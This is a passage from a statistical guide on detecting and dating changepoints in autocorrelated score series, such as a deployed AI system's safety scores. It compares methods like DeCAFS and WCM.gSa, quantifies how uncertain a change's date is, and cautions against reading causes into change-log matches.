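The simplest correction is to use the right variance in the penalty. In simulations reported in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020), a larger penalty worked surprisingly well as long as ρ was no more than about 0.5. The larger penalty lowers sensitivity, however. For segments of the same length, a drop has to be 1.7 times as large to be detected at ρ = 0.5, and three times as large at ρ = 0.8.

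The correction requires an estimate of ρ, which real changes distort. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) analyses the ratio of annual rainfall in New Bedford, Massachusetts, to that in Boston. The estimated autocorrelation falls from 0.55 to 0.27 when the analysis allows for three shifts in the mean. An operator who used the higher figure would set the penalty too high and might miss the shifts. Estimating ρ from a reference period without changes avoids this problem, if such a period exists.

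### Modelling autocorrelation and changes together

The alternative is to estimate both at once. DeCAFS, by Romano and colleagues, models each score as a level plus AR(1) noise. The level drifts slightly from day to day and occasionally jumps. The method finds the levels that minimise the total penalty for drift, noise and jumps, with a fixed penalty for each jump.

DeCAFS tells drift from autocorrelation by comparing scores that are one day apart, two days apart and so on. With ρ = 0.8 and no drift, the variance of the difference is 0.4σ² at one day and 0.72σ² at two days, and levels off at 2σ². With drift, the variance keeps growing. The distinction becomes unreliable when the drift is large, because a strongly drifting level looks much like a constant level with high autocorrelation. DeCAFS may also treat a slow, harmful decline in safety scores as ordinary drift and report no change.

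Romano and colleagues tested DeCAFS on simulated series, counting a change as found if the estimate was within two observations of the true date. DeCAFS was the most accurate method at high autocorrelation. Its main competitor was AR1Seg, from *A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean* (2014). AR1Seg removes the autocorrelation with an approximation that creates a false change next to each true one, so it then has to delete the false changes. But AR1Seg reported fewer false changes than DeCAFS when the series contained no true ones.

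Cho and Fryzlewicz (2020), in *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence*, found a similar trade-off between DeCAFS and their own method, WCM.gSa. WCM.gSa ranks possible changes by how strongly the means on either side differ, then fits an autoregressive model to decide how many to keep. One test used 2,000 observations with ρ = 0.9. When the series had no changes, DeCAFS reported at least one change in 56.5% of cases and WCM.gSa never did. When the series had 15 changes of 2σ to 4σ, DeCAFS found the right number in 75.5% of cases and WCM.gSa in 31.9%, mostly because WCM.gSa missed some changes. With two other types of noise, which did not follow an AR(1) model, WCM.gSa found the right number more often than DeCAFS.

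The choice of method matters just as much on real data. In 20 years of daily nitrogen dioxide readings from a London street, WCM.gSa found eight changes, DeCAFS found 14 and a third method found four. All three agreed to within a week on only three dates. An operator can run two methods and give most weight to the dates they share.

Romano and colleagues recommend varying the penalty, which is another useful check. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that can solve the problem for a whole range of penalties. A change that disappears after a small increase in the penalty is weak evidence. The operator should also subtract the fitted levels and check whether the residuals match the assumed noise model.

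*An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer online method that starts from the residuals of an autoregressive model. It adds up the evidence from all the residuals for every possible date and size of change, whereas a residual chart tests each residual separately. When the method raises an alarm, the estimated date of the change is the one with the strongest evidence. Fan and colleagues report more power than tests that assume independence, though the method needs a period without changes to estimate the model.

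### How uncertain the date is

A single date suggests more precision than the scores can give. For independent normal scores and a drop of known size δσ, the operator can calculate a weight for each possible first day k of the drop:

weight(k) = exp[(δ/σ) × sum of (μ − δσ/2 − s(t)) from day k to the latest day].

Dividing each weight by the total of all the weights gives a probability, if every day was equally likely beforehand. In the ten-score series, with a drop of 1σ that began on one of the ten days, the results are:

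| First day of the drop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 9% | 23% | 31% | 16% | 12% | 5% | 4% |

The third day is the best estimate of when the change happened, but it is probably wrong. There is a 95% probability that the change happened within the first six days.

Waiting for more scores would hardly narrow this range, because a score from the 20th day adds the same amount to the sum for every plausible date. Only scores close to the change help to date it. Rescoring more of the stored conversations from those six days would narrow it more, especially if the operator then analyses them by the hour.

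Larger drops are much easier to date. In the analysis by Cho and Fryzlewicz, the upper limit on the error in the date is inversely proportional to the square of the size of the change, so it is four times as large for a 1σ drop as for a 2σ drop.

Autocorrelation can make a change harder or easier to date. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) finds that ignoring strong autocorrelation makes the estimated date substantially less accurate. If the model includes autocorrelation, a sudden step can stand out clearly because neighbouring scores normally differ little. Romano and colleagues prove that, with positive autocorrelation, their method finds the exact positions of such steps as observations become ever more frequent. A drop that enters through the autocorrelated process has no such step, because the scores fall gradually.

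An operator can check the uncertainty without a formula by taking a stretch of normal scores, subtracting the estimated drop from a known day onward, and running the search on the result. Repeating this with many stretches shows how far the estimates tend to be from the true date, with the scores' real autocorrelation included.

### Comparing the date with the log of changes

The next step is to look up what changed during the likely range of dates. This requires at least a log of model, prompt and judge versions. Xie also lists the retrieval system, the tools, the use of feedback and the policy on refusals as possible sources of a shift.

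A match is weak evidence when the log is long. Suppose a team made ten changes on random days over 100 days. The chance that at least one of them falls within a given six-day range is

1 − 0.94^10 ≈ 46%,

even if none of them affected the scores. The operator should therefore fix the range before opening the log, and list every entry within it instead of stopping at the first plausible one.

The London data show how easily a nearby event can be mistaken for a cause. Cho and Fryzlewicz link a fall in nitrogen oxides, estimated at 18 March 2020, to the national lockdown of 23 March. They link another, estimated at 22 or 30 March 2019 depending on the pollutant, to a low-emission zone that opened on 8 April. Both falls are dated before the events that are supposed to explain them. The estimated dates could be wrong, or people may have changed their behaviour in advance, but we cannot tell from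 the dates alone.

A release that went live after the range of likely dates is unlikely to be the cause. If a change was logged within the range, the operator can check whether scores fell only for the users or servers that received it. The control sets of prompts and replies can show whether the model or the judge behaves differently.

Reversing the change is a more direct test, but scores can recover afterwards even if the change didn't cause the drop. An alarm is more likely after a few scores that are low by chance, so the next scores will tend to be somewhat higher whatever the operator does. Running the old and new versions at the same time, on randomly assigned conversations, avoids this problem because both versions serve the same users and are scored by the same judge.
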